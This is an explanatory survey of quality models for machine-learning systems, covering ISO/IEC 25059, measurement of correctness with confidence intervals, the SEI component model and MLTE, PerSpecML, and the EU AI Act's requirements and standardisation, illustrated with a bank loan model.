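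A firm with a machine-learning team of about ten people often lacks the staff to build a complex model, so it uses a ready-made one from a cloud provider. If the provider's service fails, the client's system fails too. The firm agrees on this risk with the client beforehand and keeps at least one less accurate model as a backup.

Another firm handles the conflict between accuracy and computing costs by setting a minimum acceptable accuracy with the client. This is the most useful practice in the study, because it produces a testable threshold. When a client wants more explainability, security or usability, the firm that specialises in maintenance usually provides it without looking for a balance. The firm accepts that the system will be harder to maintain, and it needs a larger budget.

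The balance between accuracy and explainability depends on what the client wants. At the ten-person firm, clients rarely ask for explanations as long as the system does its job. When they do, the team uses a simpler model or combines a complex model with one that people can read. But the client is the company buying the system, such as a bank, which may be content with a black box even when the applicants it turns down are not.

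Some of the 12 trade-offs look more like missing requirements. One team worked hard to make a speech recognition module more accurate, when the client mainly needed it to be fast. Indykov and colleagues record this as a conflict between accuracy and functional suitability, but a written limit on response time would probably have prevented it.

Only one of the 12 trade-offs involved fairness, which conflicted with maintainability. People who maintain a translation system can introduce their own biases, so the firm concerned keeps old versions of its data and models to trace where a bias came in. No interviewee reported that fairness reduced accuracy, though two of the firms use bias mitigation. This is weak evidence that the conflict is rare, because the researchers asked only for the most important trade-offs and spoke to one or two people per firm. They also matched the interviewees' priorities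 to a predefined list of attributes during the interviews, so the study isn't an independent check on the 11 names.

Indykov's licentiate thesis, *Towards systematic trade-off management for MLOps* (2025), combines both studies. Indykov proposes that teams deal with trade-offs explicitly at every phase of building, deploying and running a model; they currently do so only in some phases. Indykov presents this as a vision for future work, and a team that adopted it would still have to decide how much of one quality to give up for another.

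## The international standard for AI quality, ISO/IEC 25059

A committee wrote ISO/IEC 25059, the quality model for AI systems, and national standards bodies voted on its text, whereas the lists so far came from interviews and published papers. ISO (2023) published the first edition on 28 June 2023 and had marked it for revision by 31 October. The European standards body CEN approved ISO's text without changes in August 2024, though European committees are writing other standards for the EU's AI Act.

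ISO/IEC 25059 extends ISO/IEC 25010, the general quality model for software. ISO gives four reasons why AI needs the extension: an AI system can replace human decision-making, rely on noisy or incomplete data, give probabilistic results, and adapt while it runs. The standard's stated purpose is to offer common terms and a checklist.

### Six changes to the tree

The first edition keeps the eight top-level characteristics of the 2011 edition of ISO/IEC 25010. It adds five sub-characteristics and modifies an existing one, across four of those characteristics.

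| Sub-characteristic | Sits under | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness (modified) | Functional suitability | The system gives correct results with the precision needed |
| Functional adaptability | Functional suitability | The system learns accurately from data or its own past actions, and uses this in later predictions |
| User controllability | Usability | A user can step in appropriately and in time |
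| Transparency | Usability | The relevant people receive appropriate information about the system |
| Robustness | Reliability | The system keeps its level of functional correctness under any circumstances |
| Intervenability | Security | An operator can step in in time to prevent harm or hazard |

ISO/IEC 25059 changes functional correctness by adding a note that AI systems do not usually give correct results in every circumstance. In the draft that members voted on before publication, ISO (2022) explains that people should expect a certain error rate and must therefore measure correctness and incorrectness carefully.

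A separate model covers quality in use, or what happens when particular people use the product in a particular setting. The standard adds two sub-characteristics to this model: transparency, this time under satisfaction, and societal and ethical risk mitigation, under freedom from risk.

User controllability and intervenability have nearly the same definition but are in different branches. At the bank, a loan officer who overrides one refusal would be using user controllability, while a manager who switches the model off because it has started refusing everybody would be using intervenability. According to the 2022 draft, the key to intervenability is that someone can observe the system's state and move it from an unsafe state to a safe one. That sounds like safety, but the 2011 tree has no safety branch, which may be why intervenability was placed under security.

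Functional adaptability has a different problem, because more of it can make a system worse. ISO warns in the same draft that a system that learns from its own earlier choices can reinforce a human bias. If the bank retrains its model every month on the loans the model granted, the training data will never show which of the refused applicants would have repaid. Requiring a minimum level of adaptability would make little sense here.

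### Robustness "under any circumstances"

In the 2022 draft, "any circumstances" includes unseen, biased, adversarial and invalid inputs, external interference, and harsh environmental conditions. No finite test can establish that a system copes with all of these, because it could still fail on an untested input. A formal proof can cover infinitely many inputs, but only within a specified region.

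The definition also fits badly with the note on functional correctness. If the bank's model is right about 96% of applicants overall but 88% of self-employed ones, it has not kept its level of correctness in that circumstance. Any model that makes mistakes does worse than its average on some group of cases, so no imperfect model could be fully robust in this sense. ISO defines robustness as a degree, so a system can be partly robust. But the definition gives no scale, so two testers could easily disagree on whether a system that handles fog but not snow is more robust than one that does the reverse.

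ISO (2024) narrows the idea considerably in ISO/IEC TS 25058, a technical specification with guidance on evaluating AI systems. It says evaluators should measure robustness "under normal operational conditions", within a domain that has clearly defined attributes. A team can test that, and the guidance adds that a system should also endure "long-tail, black swan and abnormal events" and handle unforeseen attacks. Nobody can write a test scenario for an unforeseen event, but the guidance also suggests a backup for uncertain cases, such as a queue for manual review. The bank could check that every application on which the model's confidence falls below some limit reaches a loan officer. It would also have to check that the confidence scores are reliable, and the guidance recommends calibrating them against test data.

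### Fairness in a note

ISO/IEC 25059 has no separate entry for fairness or explainability. Both appear in a note to the definition of societal and ethical risk mitigation, in a list that also includes accountability, privacy, respect for the rule of law and labour practices. The definition covers only the degree to which a system mitigates potential risks to society. A team that uses the standard as a checklist will not learn from it what fairness means or what to compare.

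Transparency, as the standard uses the term, doesn't cover explainability. The 2022 draft describes it as making available things like the model used, the training data, performance benchmarks and logs. The bank could publish all of these without telling a declined applicant why it said no. In the interview-based catalogue, transparency means almost the opposite, that a user can infer the reason for a particular decision.

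The omissions were at least partly deliberate. Natale (2022), in *Extensions of ISO/IEC 25000 Quality Models to the Context of Artificial Intelligence*, an account from the Italian standards community, reports that the same working group was defining explainability and safety in other standards, and that measures would come in a separate one. This split is reasonable for a committee, but a company that buys only ISO/IEC 25059 gets neither those definitions nor the measures.

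An earlier proposal listed explainability separately. *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kuwajima and Ishikawa, 2019) compares the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI with SQuaRE, the ISO/IEC 25000 series that now includes both 25010 and 25059. It proposes widening usability into "collaboratability", with controllability and explainability beneath it, because people now supervise systems that act on their own as well as giving them commands. It also adds risk to human autonomy under freedom from risk, with unfairness as a separate risk alongside it. ISO's version includes controllability but combines the other additions in one sub-characteristic.

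### The second edition

ISO (2025) circulated a draft of the second edition for a vote that opened on 18 December 2025 and closed on 12 March 2026. ISO lists the draft as under development, at the "close of voting" stage. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a reference page for software architects, calls it a final draft, which is a later stage. The catalogue entry for the European version gives a publication date of July 2027. The 2023 edition remains current until the new one is published.

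Much of the revision aligns the model with the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 25010. The most useful addition is that edition's safety characteristic, which has five sub-characteristics, including "fail safe" and "hazard warning". These give a team working on driver assistance a starting point. Intervenability stays under security, even though its definition is about preventing harm.

The draft also adds environmental sustainability under performance efficiency. Its definition, taken from another standard, is a state in which the ecosystem and its functions are maintained for present and future generations. Unlike the neighbouring definitions, which describe the degree to which a product does something, this one describes the state of the ecosystem, so no tester could measure it on the bank's loan model. De Martino and Palomba's "energy consumption" is narrower, and an engineer can measure it with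 a meter.

A third tree, for AI services, is new as well. It builds on an existing ISO model for IT services and adds three items:

- traceability, the degree to which someone can trace a service's outcomes to or from users' needs;
- service adaptability, the degree to which the provider can adapt the service to such things as the skill of employees or the way they communicate with users;
- customizability, the degree to which the provider can tailor the service at users' request.

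These would matter to a bank that rents its model from a cloud provider.

The draft's definition of robustness still includes the phrase "under any circumstances", and fairness and explainability are still in the note. The draft does define selection bias, which occurs when the samples in a data set do not represent the real world, as in the bank's fairness test. It is also unpolished in places. For example, a note about social sustainability appears under the definition of the engineering verb "control".

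### Who supplies the measures

The most common complaint about the standard is that it tells nobody how to measure anything. Hamdani, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Contributions in Quality of AI-Based Software*, reviewed 33 studies published between January 2020 and January 2026. They classed 13 as mainly about the limits of existing quality models. Oviedo and colleagues, for instance, object that ISO/IEC 25059 has no metrics, and others find its AI-specific entries too few or ask for test methods and thresholds. (A separate objection, taken up by *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026), is that the standard mixes properties of the whole system with properties of the learned component.)

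The figure of 13 out of 33 probably overstates how widespread the complaint is, because Hamdani and colleagues searched for phrases such as "quality model" and "quality assessment", and anyone who proposes a new quality model has a reason to criticise the old one. Researchers have mostly responded to the shortage of measures by adding more attributes to measure. One group extended the standard with a new dimension called "Humanity" and more than 30 further attributes, and another added three dimensions and 35 sub-attributes for safety-critical systems. Only five of the 33 studies contribute a metric, and two contribute a tool.

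Kuwajima and Ishikawa found that some of the measures in SQuaRE don't carry over to learned software. Functional completeness, for example, depends on counting the missing functions and the specified ones, which is possible for a conventional program. But a pedestrian detector has one large, fuzzy function, specified by a collection of images, and it may succeed at a task one day and fail at it another. Cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program, always gives the same score for a neural network because there is only one path.

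Kuwajima and Ishikawa proposed splitting the data into application-specific parts, such as types of pedestrian in types of weather, and judging each part as if it were a function. They also wanted evaluators to say whether a measure refers to training, test or operational data, and to indicate its uncertainty. They left the measure for ease of modification as an open problem because nobody knew how to predict how long a model would take to retrain.

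TS 25058, published in January 2024, is the closest ISO has come to an official response on measures. It does not give "exact measurements and thresholds, as these vary depending on the nature of each system". For many sub-characteristics, including functional completeness, it refers evaluators to ISO/IEC 25023, the 2016 standard for measuring software in general. This brings back the counting of functions that Kuwajima and Ishikawa had criticised in 2019.

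The guidance is more helpful on the entries that are specific to AI. To evaluate user controllability, a team should test whether each control works, how long it takes, how many operations it needs, and whether it still works when something else has failed. The bank could turn this directly into a requirement that a loan officer be able to stop a pending refusal within ten seconds. For functional correctness, the guidance recommends keeping training, validation and test data separate, choosing cut-off values with business users, and testing the model on known groups of people for "positive or negative bias creep". The last test is close to a fairness test, but the guidance gives no measure or limit for it.

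ISO is developing a successor, this time as a full international standard, with "Measurement" added to the title. ISO's project listing gives its registration date as 25 July 2025. According to ISO, the standard will contain "a set of quality measures" for the models in 25059, and a working group has prepared a draft. The bank would still have to set the threshold, the test conditions and the confidence level.

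### Confidence in a pass rate

Others have tried to fill the gap for functional correctness. Oviedo and colleagues count a requirement as accurate if the system's success rate reaches a set threshold, and use a formula to decide how many tests to run. Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, object that this gives a yes or no without indicating how sure anyone can be of it. Their own method has four steps:

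1. Agree with the people concerned on a limit, such as "at least 70% correct".
2. Draw a test sample that represents the important kinds of cases in their real proportions.
3. Estimate a 95% confidence interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing 1,000 new samples from the test results, with repeats allowed, and seeing how much the success rate varies.
4. Divide the distance from the average rate to the limit by the distance from the average rate to the lower end of the interval.

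The result is a capability index, adapted from quality control in manufacturing. Below 1, the system is unacceptable; above 2, it is excellent.

Albertini and colleagues applied the method to two systems. The first estimates free space on the cargo decks of oil platforms from photographs, and had to be right at least 70% of the time. It was right on 35 of 42 images, or 83%. The interval ran from 71.4% to 92.9%, which gives an index of

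(0.834 − 0.70) / (0.834 − 0.714) ≈ 1.12.

They judged that the company could consider deploying it, with monitoring. The second system detects credit card fraud and had to catch 98% of frauds. It caught 8,951 of 9,033 (99.1%) and scored 1.98.

The second interval does not match the counts. Albertini and colleagues report 98.55% to 99.67%, which would fit a sample of about 1,100 frauds. With 9,033 frauds, the interval should be roughly 98.9% to 99.3% and the index about 5.6, though the system passes either way.

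Four experts found the method suitable and said they would use it. Two of them had led work on the systems in question, and all four based their opinions on a presentation, so their approval is weak support at most. One asked whether the index adds anything when a result is clearly good or clearly bad.

A bigger problem with the index is that the width of the interval depends heavily on the number of test cases, yet Albertini and colleagues read a narrow margin as a sign of the model's "instability". With four times as many images and the same success rate, the index for the cargo system would roughly double, from "minimum" to "excellent", without any change in the system, so the interval itself is more useful than the index.

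Suppose the bank has a model that reads the applicant's income from a payslip, and requires it to be right at least 95% of the time. In a test on 1,000 payslips, the model gets 960 right, so it appears to pass by one percentage point.

The Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, consists of every true rate *p* that is compatible with the result, in the sense that the observed 0.96 lies within 1.96 standard errors of it:

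|0.96 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / 1000).

Solving this for *p* gives a range from about 94.6% to 97.0%. The model's true rate could therefore be below 95%, so the bank has not shown that the model meets the requirement. A model with a true rate of exactly 95% would score 960 or better in about 8% of such tests. To pass, this model would have needed 964 correct answers, or the same 96% on about 1,825 payslips.

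The bank hasn't shown that the model fails, either. If the requirement had said that the test must not show that the rate is below 95%, the same 960 answers would pass. So the requirement has to state who bears the burden of proof as well as a confidence level.

With small samples, two testers who agreed on the measure, the threshold, the images and "95% confidence" could still reach opposite verdicts if they calculated the interval differently. For the cargo system's 35 out of 42, the Wilson interval runs from 69.4% to 91.7%. Its lower end is below the 70% limit, so the system narrowly fails, although it narrowly passed with bootstrapping.

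Splitting the data, as Kuwajima and Ishikawa recommend, makes the samples even smaller. If 50 of the 1,000 payslips are handwritten and the model reads 45 of them correctly, the interval for handwritten payslips runs from about 79% to 96%. The bank would learn very little from such a wide range about whether it can trust the model with handwritten payslips, and would need to find several hundred more.

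## A quality model for the learned component alone

The people who trained the bank's payslip model can run the payslip test, but they can't test for much of what ISO/IEC 25059 covers, because the standard lists properties of the whole system alongside those of the learned component. In February 2026, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute published a quality model that covers only the component. It is intended for situations where one team trains the model while another builds the system around it, or where the data scientists who train the model have never worked with quality attributes.

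Co-existence, an entry in the general software standard, illustrates the problem. It is a product's ability to share hardware and other resources with other products without harming them. A contractor building the bank's loan model doesn't know what else runs on the bank's servers, so it can't test co-existence. It can measure how much memory the model uses, but it can't judge whether 6 gigabytes is too much until the bank says how much it can spare. If the bank sets a limit of 8 gigabytes, that limit is a system-derived requirement, meaning one placed on the component because the whole system needs it.

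The attributes on a general list therefore fall into three types:

- Some belong to the whole system, such as co-existence, and only the bank can test them.
- Some belong to the component, such as reproducibility, which asks whether training again on similar data produces a model that works the same way.
- Others, such as response time, allow a test on the component, but the limit has to come from the system.

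About a third of the institute's definitions contain "specified", "required" or a similar word, which marks the place where such a limit goes.

### From 163 attributes to 30

The researchers collected 163 attributes from three standards, including ISO/IEC 25010, and two studies, including the interview-based catalogue by Habibullah and colleagues. They sorted the attributes into 80 groups by card sorting, in which people put similar items into piles. They judged that a developer could test 44 of these groups on the component, and reduced the 44 to 30 attributes in seven categories. Their initial agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.539. They resolved their disagreements by discussion, and another colleague joined the last step to give a fresh view.

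| Category | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Behaviour analysis | analyzability, monitorability, testability, understandability |
| Confidence | explainability, functional correctness, interpretability |
| Consistency | repeatability, reproducibility |
| Continued operation | deployability, resilience, reliability, resource utilization, robustness, time behaviour |
| Maintenance and evolution | domain adaptability, maintainability, modifiability, portability, replaceability, retrainability, reusability |
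| Responsible AI | compliance, economic risk, fairness, health and safety risk, inclusivity, societal and ethical risk |
| Security and privacy | privacy, resistance |

Scalability was in the starting material, but the researchers unanimously dropped it in the first round of filtering because a scalability test mostly measures the servers that run the model and the architecture around them. The component contributes its speed and how easily someone can deploy more copies of it, which the list already covers as time behaviour and deployability. If the bank expects ten times as many applications in December, it should give the contractor a limit on seconds per application and test the rest of the system itself.

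The three risk entries fit this principle less well. The harm a loan model does to society depends on what the bank does with the model's results, for instance whether it lets declined applicants appeal. A contractor can't test that, just as it can't test co-existence.

The model also omits data quality. The researchers consider it very important but want to cover it in a separate quality model, which they have not yet developed.

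### What the definitions give a tester

The definition of robustness clearly improves on ISO's. A robust component preserves its level of functional correctness "under specified fault modes or conditions", whereas ISO's wording is "any circumstances". A team can specify conditions such as fog, snow and a dirty lens, and test each one. Deliberate misuse comes under a separate attribute, resistance, so a team concerned about tampering has to read both entries.

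Fairness means that results are "not biased towards certain populations", with race, gender and income as examples of protected attributes. The definition doesn't specify what to compare, which makes income a difficult attribute for a bank. A loan model that didn't use income would be useless, but one that favours people with high incomes is literally biased towards a population. The bank has to decide which differences count as bias before anyone can test for it.

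The definitions of explainability and interpretability are easier to tell apart here than in most lists. An explainable component provides information that can explain its outputs in human terms. An interpretable one is transparent in its execution and produces information about how its inputs relate to its outputs. A table showing how much each field on the form changed the applicant's score would help with interpretability, but it would explain the refusal only if the applicant could understand it.

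Privacy means nobody can map the component's outputs to personally identified information in its inputs. This is narrower than the working definition at the start, because a model that never reveals a name or an address might still reveal that a particular person once borrowed from the bank.

The quality model defines safety as the capability to mitigate risks to the health and safety "of system users". The user of a driver-assistance system is the driver, so a literal reading would leave out pedestrians.

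### What 22 practitioners thought

In 2025, the institute surveyed 22 practitioners about their testing and the list. They mainly tested accuracy. They ranked reliability, testability, deployability, functional correctness and robustness as the most important qualities to test. The bottom five were domain adaptability, portability, replaceability, reusability and explainability.

Participants considered resistance the hardest attribute to test, followed by resilience, societal and ethical risk, interpretability and explainability. They considered resource utilization, retrainability, monitorability, reproducibility and time behaviour the easiest. Explainability was therefore rated both unimportant and hard to test, and the researchers suspect that effective ways to test it don't exist yet. The ratings alone can't show whether participants neglect explainability because it is hard to test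 or because their products don't need it, as may be the case for a model that predicts when a pump will fail and doesn't turn down applicants who might want a reason.

Opinions differed most on the responsible-AI attributes, which also received the most "not important" ratings. The researchers suggest that people may find these attributes too difficult to test to be worth the effort, or may assume that someone else handles them, for instance during data collection. The second explanation would be worrying in projects where different people collect the data and test the model, since each group may assume the other is responsible.

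Scalability came up again when respondents named it among the ten most important attributes to test, and some listed it as missing from the model. The researchers kept it out, which is consistent with their principle, but the responses suggest that practitioners draw the line between component and system differently.

Survey respondents also judged whether each attribute applies to conventional models, large language models or both, and chose both for 70% of the attributes. They saw particular difficulties with language models because the correct answer is often unclear, and a team that didn't train the model can't rule out that the test questions were in the training data.

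With 22 people, the exact order of the attributes means little. If 11 of them call an attribute important, the 95% interval for practitioners in general runs from about 31% to 69%, even if the 22 are a random sample. All 22 agreed that considering quality attributes in testing leads to detecting more problems earlier. That result is statistically firmer, but few people would probably disagree with the statement, and it isn't about this particular list. The researchers acknowledge the small sample and plan a larger evaluation.

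### From an attribute to a test

The institute has built the quality model into MLTE (pronounced "melt"), an open-source tool for testing learned components. Maffey, Cruickshank and colleagues first proposed MLTE in *MLTEing Models* (2023) to remedy poor communication between teams. In one of their examples, data scientists deliver a model that is accurate enough but far too slow for the product, because nobody told them about the time limit. The early version of MLTE sorted properties into functionality, robustness and costs, with no category for fairness or privacy.

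In MLTE's *Machine Learning Test and Evaluation*, the model's developers first negotiate with the people who need it. They record their agreement on a "negotiation card", using the quality model as a shared vocabulary. The developers then train a model and check whether it beats an agreed baseline. If it does, they test it against the system-derived requirements, store the results as evidence and generate a report. If the results are unsatisfactory, the two sides negotiate again. Developers can look for ready-made test code in a catalogue organised by the quality model's attributes, though MLTE's *Test Catalog* describes this feature as still under development.

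Each requirement on the card takes the form of a scenario with six parts. Brower-Sinning, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation*, show how to turn these into a test:

- The stimulus and its source, such as a visitor's blurry photo, determine the test data.
- The environment, such as normal operation, determines the conditions to reproduce.
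- The artifact is always the model.
- The response and the response measure determine what to measure and when the model passes.

The example is an app that identifies flowers in a botanical garden. The model has to run on the small devices that the garden lends to visitors, using at most 512 megabytes of memory and 30% of the processor. This requirement comes directly from the system, and any developer could check it.

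The fairness requirement is that the model must be at least 90% accurate in each section of the garden. This form is right, and the bank could use it with groups of applicants instead of sections. But neither the six parts nor Habibullah and colleagues' template includes a confidence level. With only 20 photos from the succulent section, a model that is right 85% of the time there has about a 40% chance of passing.

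A more serious flaw in the robustness requirement is that a team can help its model pass by testing it on fewer photos. The model should recognise blurred photos as often as sharp ones, and in effect it passes unless the Wilcoxon rank-sum test finds a significant difference at the 0.05 level. Suppose it recognises 45 of 50 sharp photos and 40 of 50 blurred ones. The p-value is about 0.16, so the model passes despite a drop of ten percentage points. With 500 photos of each kind and the same rates, it would clearly fail. Requiring the team to show that the drop is within a set limit, as in the bank's fairness test, would remove the incentive to test less.

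For interpretability, the app must return with every answer a heat map of the pixels that mattered most. A developer can check that the heat map is there, but this check doesn't show whether visitors learn anything from it.

Several teams in an organisation that builds models for field use have adopted MLTE, after many of their models failed during integration or operation. According to Brower-Sinning and colleagues, users report that they identify more requirements and catch failures earlier. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from the tool's own developers, who give no counts of failures before and after adoption. They have yet to carry out a planned user study of the quality model within MLTE.

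### A checklist for the whole specification

*A Catalogue of Concerns for Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Villamizar, Kalinowski and Lopes, 2022) takes nearly the opposite approach. It lists 45 things to discuss before building a system, under five perspectives: objectives, user experience, infrastructure, model and data. Many of them aren't quality attributes. "Forcefulness", for example, is how strongly the system pushes its user to follow the model. At the bank, this decides whether a refusal takes effect automatically or reaches a loan officer as advice, which no list for the learned component alone would include.

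The entries list what a team should specify, without measures or limits. Explainability is under the model category, bias and privacy are under data, and safety is under infrastructure. Robustness has no entry. Eight practitioners discussed the catalogue in a 45-minute focus group. They found it useful and said they had been unaware of many of the concerns.

The group developed the catalogue into a method called PerSpecML. *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Villamizar, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) reports three rounds of testing. The catalogue now had 59 concerns, linked to 28 tasks and to the people who should discuss them. It still omitted robustness, and safety no longer had its own entry and appeared only as an example under "integration".

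In the first round, 68 professionals and students used an early version to specify a model that sorts a bank's customers into good and bad payers. They rated its usefulness at 3.7 out of 4 and its ease of use at 3.1, and only six thought something was missing. Six practitioners then reviewed specifications that the researchers had written for two already finished projects at oil refineries. One of them noted that the original team had considered forcefulness only late in the validation phase, and that the checklist would have led them to consider it at the start. Finally, 14 practitioners at a Brazilian e-commerce company specified two real systems from scratch, and 12 of them strongly agreed that the method was easy to use. An experienced data scientist was less sure that the resulting specifications were clear enough.

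The remark about forcefulness is the study's best evidence, because it concerns something a real project had dealt with late. The rest is mostly opinion. No other team specified the same systems without the checklist, so the study can't show how many concerns people would have missed.

Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski (2025), in *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements*, acknowledge that they didn't design PerSpecML mainly for trustworthiness and plan to add concerns from the EU's AI Act. Their sample requirement for robustness, "The system architecture shall performance under input perturbations", is missing a verb and gives no threshold.

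Romao, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, used the method in a project to protect a Brazilian security company's customers from online fraud. By then the method had 60 concerns. The people involved found that it improved communication and helped them judge early what was feasible, but they still had trouble turning the concerns into requirements that developers could work on.

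## Trustworthiness lists in public policy in the EU and the US

Companies are not legally required to follow PerSpecML or ISO/IEC 25059. Governments have also drawn up lists of desirable qualities, usually under the name "trustworthy AI". The European Union has turned much of its list into legal duties, while the United States has kept its list voluntary.

### Seven requirements and a questionnaire

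In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people from companies, universities and civil society to a High-Level Expert Group on AI. In April 2019 the group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which contain seven requirements:

1. Human agency and oversight: people keep their fundamental rights and can supervise the system.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system resists attacks, has a fallback plan, and gives accurate and reproducible results.
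3. Privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data, checks the quality of its data and controls who sees them.
4. Transparency: people can trace and explain the system's decisions, and know when they are dealing with a machine.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias, people with disabilities can use it, and those it affects have a say.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: developers consider the effects on the environment, on social life and on democracy.
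7. Accountability: auditors can examine the system, and the organisation reports harm, documents trade-offs and offers redress.

Some of these are quality attributes of software, while others, such as offering redress, are duties of an organisation. The group also said that developers should reason about trade-offs openly and document them, and that they should not go ahead with the system in that form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists.

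In July 2020, after a trial with more than 350 participants, the group turned the guidelines into a self-assessment questionnaire, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*. Its fairness questions cover whether the developers considered several definitions of fairness before choosing one, whether they consulted the people affected, and whether they have a way to measure fairness. The interview-based catalogue doesn't cover the last two. But the bank could truthfully answer yes to all of these questions and still refuse creditworthy women twice as often as creditworthy men, because the questionnaire sets no limit on such a disparity.

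### From the guidelines to Articles 9 to 15

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Articles 9 to 15 contain its main requirements for "high-risk" systems, which are those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. These include systems that assess creditworthiness, so the bank's loan model would count. The requirements fall mainly on the "provider", who develops the system or puts it on the market, and less on the "deployer", who uses it. If a contractor builds the loan system, the contractor is the provider and the bank is the deployer, but a bank that builds its own system is both.

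The expert group's seven requirements are still recognisable in the Act, but they have moved around a good deal:

| 2019 requirement | In Articles 9 to 15 | Elsewhere or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight (Article 14); risks to fundamental rights (Article 9) | |
| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15); risks to safety (Article 9) | Reproducibility has no article |
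| Privacy and data governance | Data governance (Article 10) | Privacy is mostly a matter for data-protection law |
| Transparency | Automatic logs (Article 12); information for deployers (Article 13) | Explanations for affected people are in Article 86 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Bias (Article 10) | Accessibility is in Article 16; involving those affected is voluntary |
| Societal and environmental well-being | | Voluntary codes of conduct |
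| Accountability | Technical documentation (Article 11); balance between requirements (Article 9) | Quality management is in Article 17; complaints are in Article 85 |

Fairness changed the most: it had its own heading in 2019, but the Act covers bias mainly in Article 10, which is about data. Providers must examine their data sets for biases that are likely to harm people's health or safety, affect their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and must take "appropriate measures" against them. This fits the bank's problem with the one district, because that problem began in its old records.

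A model can treat groups unequally even if its data are representative, and so can loan officers when they handle the cases that reach them. Articles 9, 13 and 15 of the EU AI Act cover some of this. Article 9 requires risk management to cover risks to fundamental rights, which include discrimination. Article 13 requires instructions that describe, when appropriate, how well the system performs for specific groups. Article 15 deals with biased results that feed back into a system that keeps learning after its release. None of these articles limits the gap between groups.

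The AI Act's transparency requirement has a narrower audience than the one in the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. Article 13 requires that a bank using a credit-scoring system be able to interpret its results and use them properly. A declined applicant who wants an explanation has to rely on Article 86 or on data-protection law, under which the EU's Court of Justice has ruled on what an explanation must contain.

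Environmental well-being lost its place among the binding requirements, although European committees are drafting a standard for measuring the environmental impact of AI systems.

Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity share one article, but a team shouldn't treat them as one requirement. A driver-assistance system could be accurate on clear days, fail in fog, and be easy for an outsider to tamper with, so it needs three separate tests. (Cars themselves are largely outside these articles, because the Act leaves them to vehicle-approval law.)

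### What counts as "appropriate"

Article 15 requires providers to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The other articles similarly require "sufficiently representative" data, "sufficiently transparent" systems that people can oversee "effectively", and remaining risk that the provider judges to be "acceptable".

Article 9 contains the clause closest to a checkable requirement. Providers must test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose, so they can't choose a convenient threshold after running the tests. The clause covers two of the four parts, a measure and a threshold, but the Act specifies neither and doesn't set a confidence level. If the contractor's loan model is right about 96% of applicants, the contractor has to declare that figure in the instructions, but the Act provides no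 way to tell whether 96% is enough.

Lawmakers had a good reason to be vague, because the same article applies to loan models, software that sorts job applications and systems that grade exams, and any single number would be wrong for most of them. EU product law deals with this problem by setting broad "essential requirements". At the Commission's request, European standards bodies then write standards that show how to meet them. If the Commission is satisfied with a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, making it a harmonised standard with legal effect.

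A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity" with the parts of the law that the standard covers. According to the European Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who have to show that the system does not conform. The burden of proof could decide whether a product stays on the market. Providers may comply without a harmonised standard, but then they have to show conformity themselves. ISO/IEC 25059 is a European standard but not a harmonised one, so following it does not give a provider the presumption.

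These standards probably won't contain the missing numbers, at least for most systems. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 policy brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out what the standards should cover. It warns that they may be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, or to specify how to measure robustness. They are mainly meant to ensure that the metrics and thresholds a provider selects are "demonstrably appropriate and effective". The brief likewise says that a standard can't list every human oversight measure in advance, but can require a provider to test whether the chosen measures prevent harm, with real people taking part where necessary.

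The Act therefore leaves the choice to the standard, which leaves it to the provider. The bank's contractor would still have to pick its own limit on the gap between men and women, but it would also have to document its reasons and produce evidence that an auditor can examine. This is more than the self-assessment list required, since nobody checks the answers to that list.

The JRC brief also explains why Europe did not simply adopt existing international standards. These tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, while the Act protects individuals. For example, a bank managing its own risks would worry about loans that go bad, but it might barely count a model's wrongful refusal of a creditworthy applicant as a risk, because the refusal costs the bank little.

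### Waiting for the standards

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023. The work went to JTC 21, a joint committee on AI that CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, have had since 2021. The committee missed its original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

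The two bodies then tried to speed things up. In September 2025 their technical board put off any new AI project not directly linked to the Commission's request, as the European Trade Union Confederation reported in ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). In October the boards went further. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two exceptional measures:

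- A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then circulate them to the working groups for final comments.
- Each draft would still go through a public enquiry, but if the outcome was positive, the bodies would skip the formal vote that normally follows.

The aim was to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

Skipping the vote can delay corrections, because after a positive enquiry the committee will address any comments only in the next version of the standard. For example, if a draft on bias passes even though a consumer group has pointed out that it overlooks age discrimination, companies could rely on the uncorrected version until the committee finishes the next one. The fast-tracked drafts include work on bias and data sets, according to the law firm CMS. It reports that supporters see a fair balance between urgency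 and transparency, while critics think a smaller circle of drafters weakens the principle of consensus.

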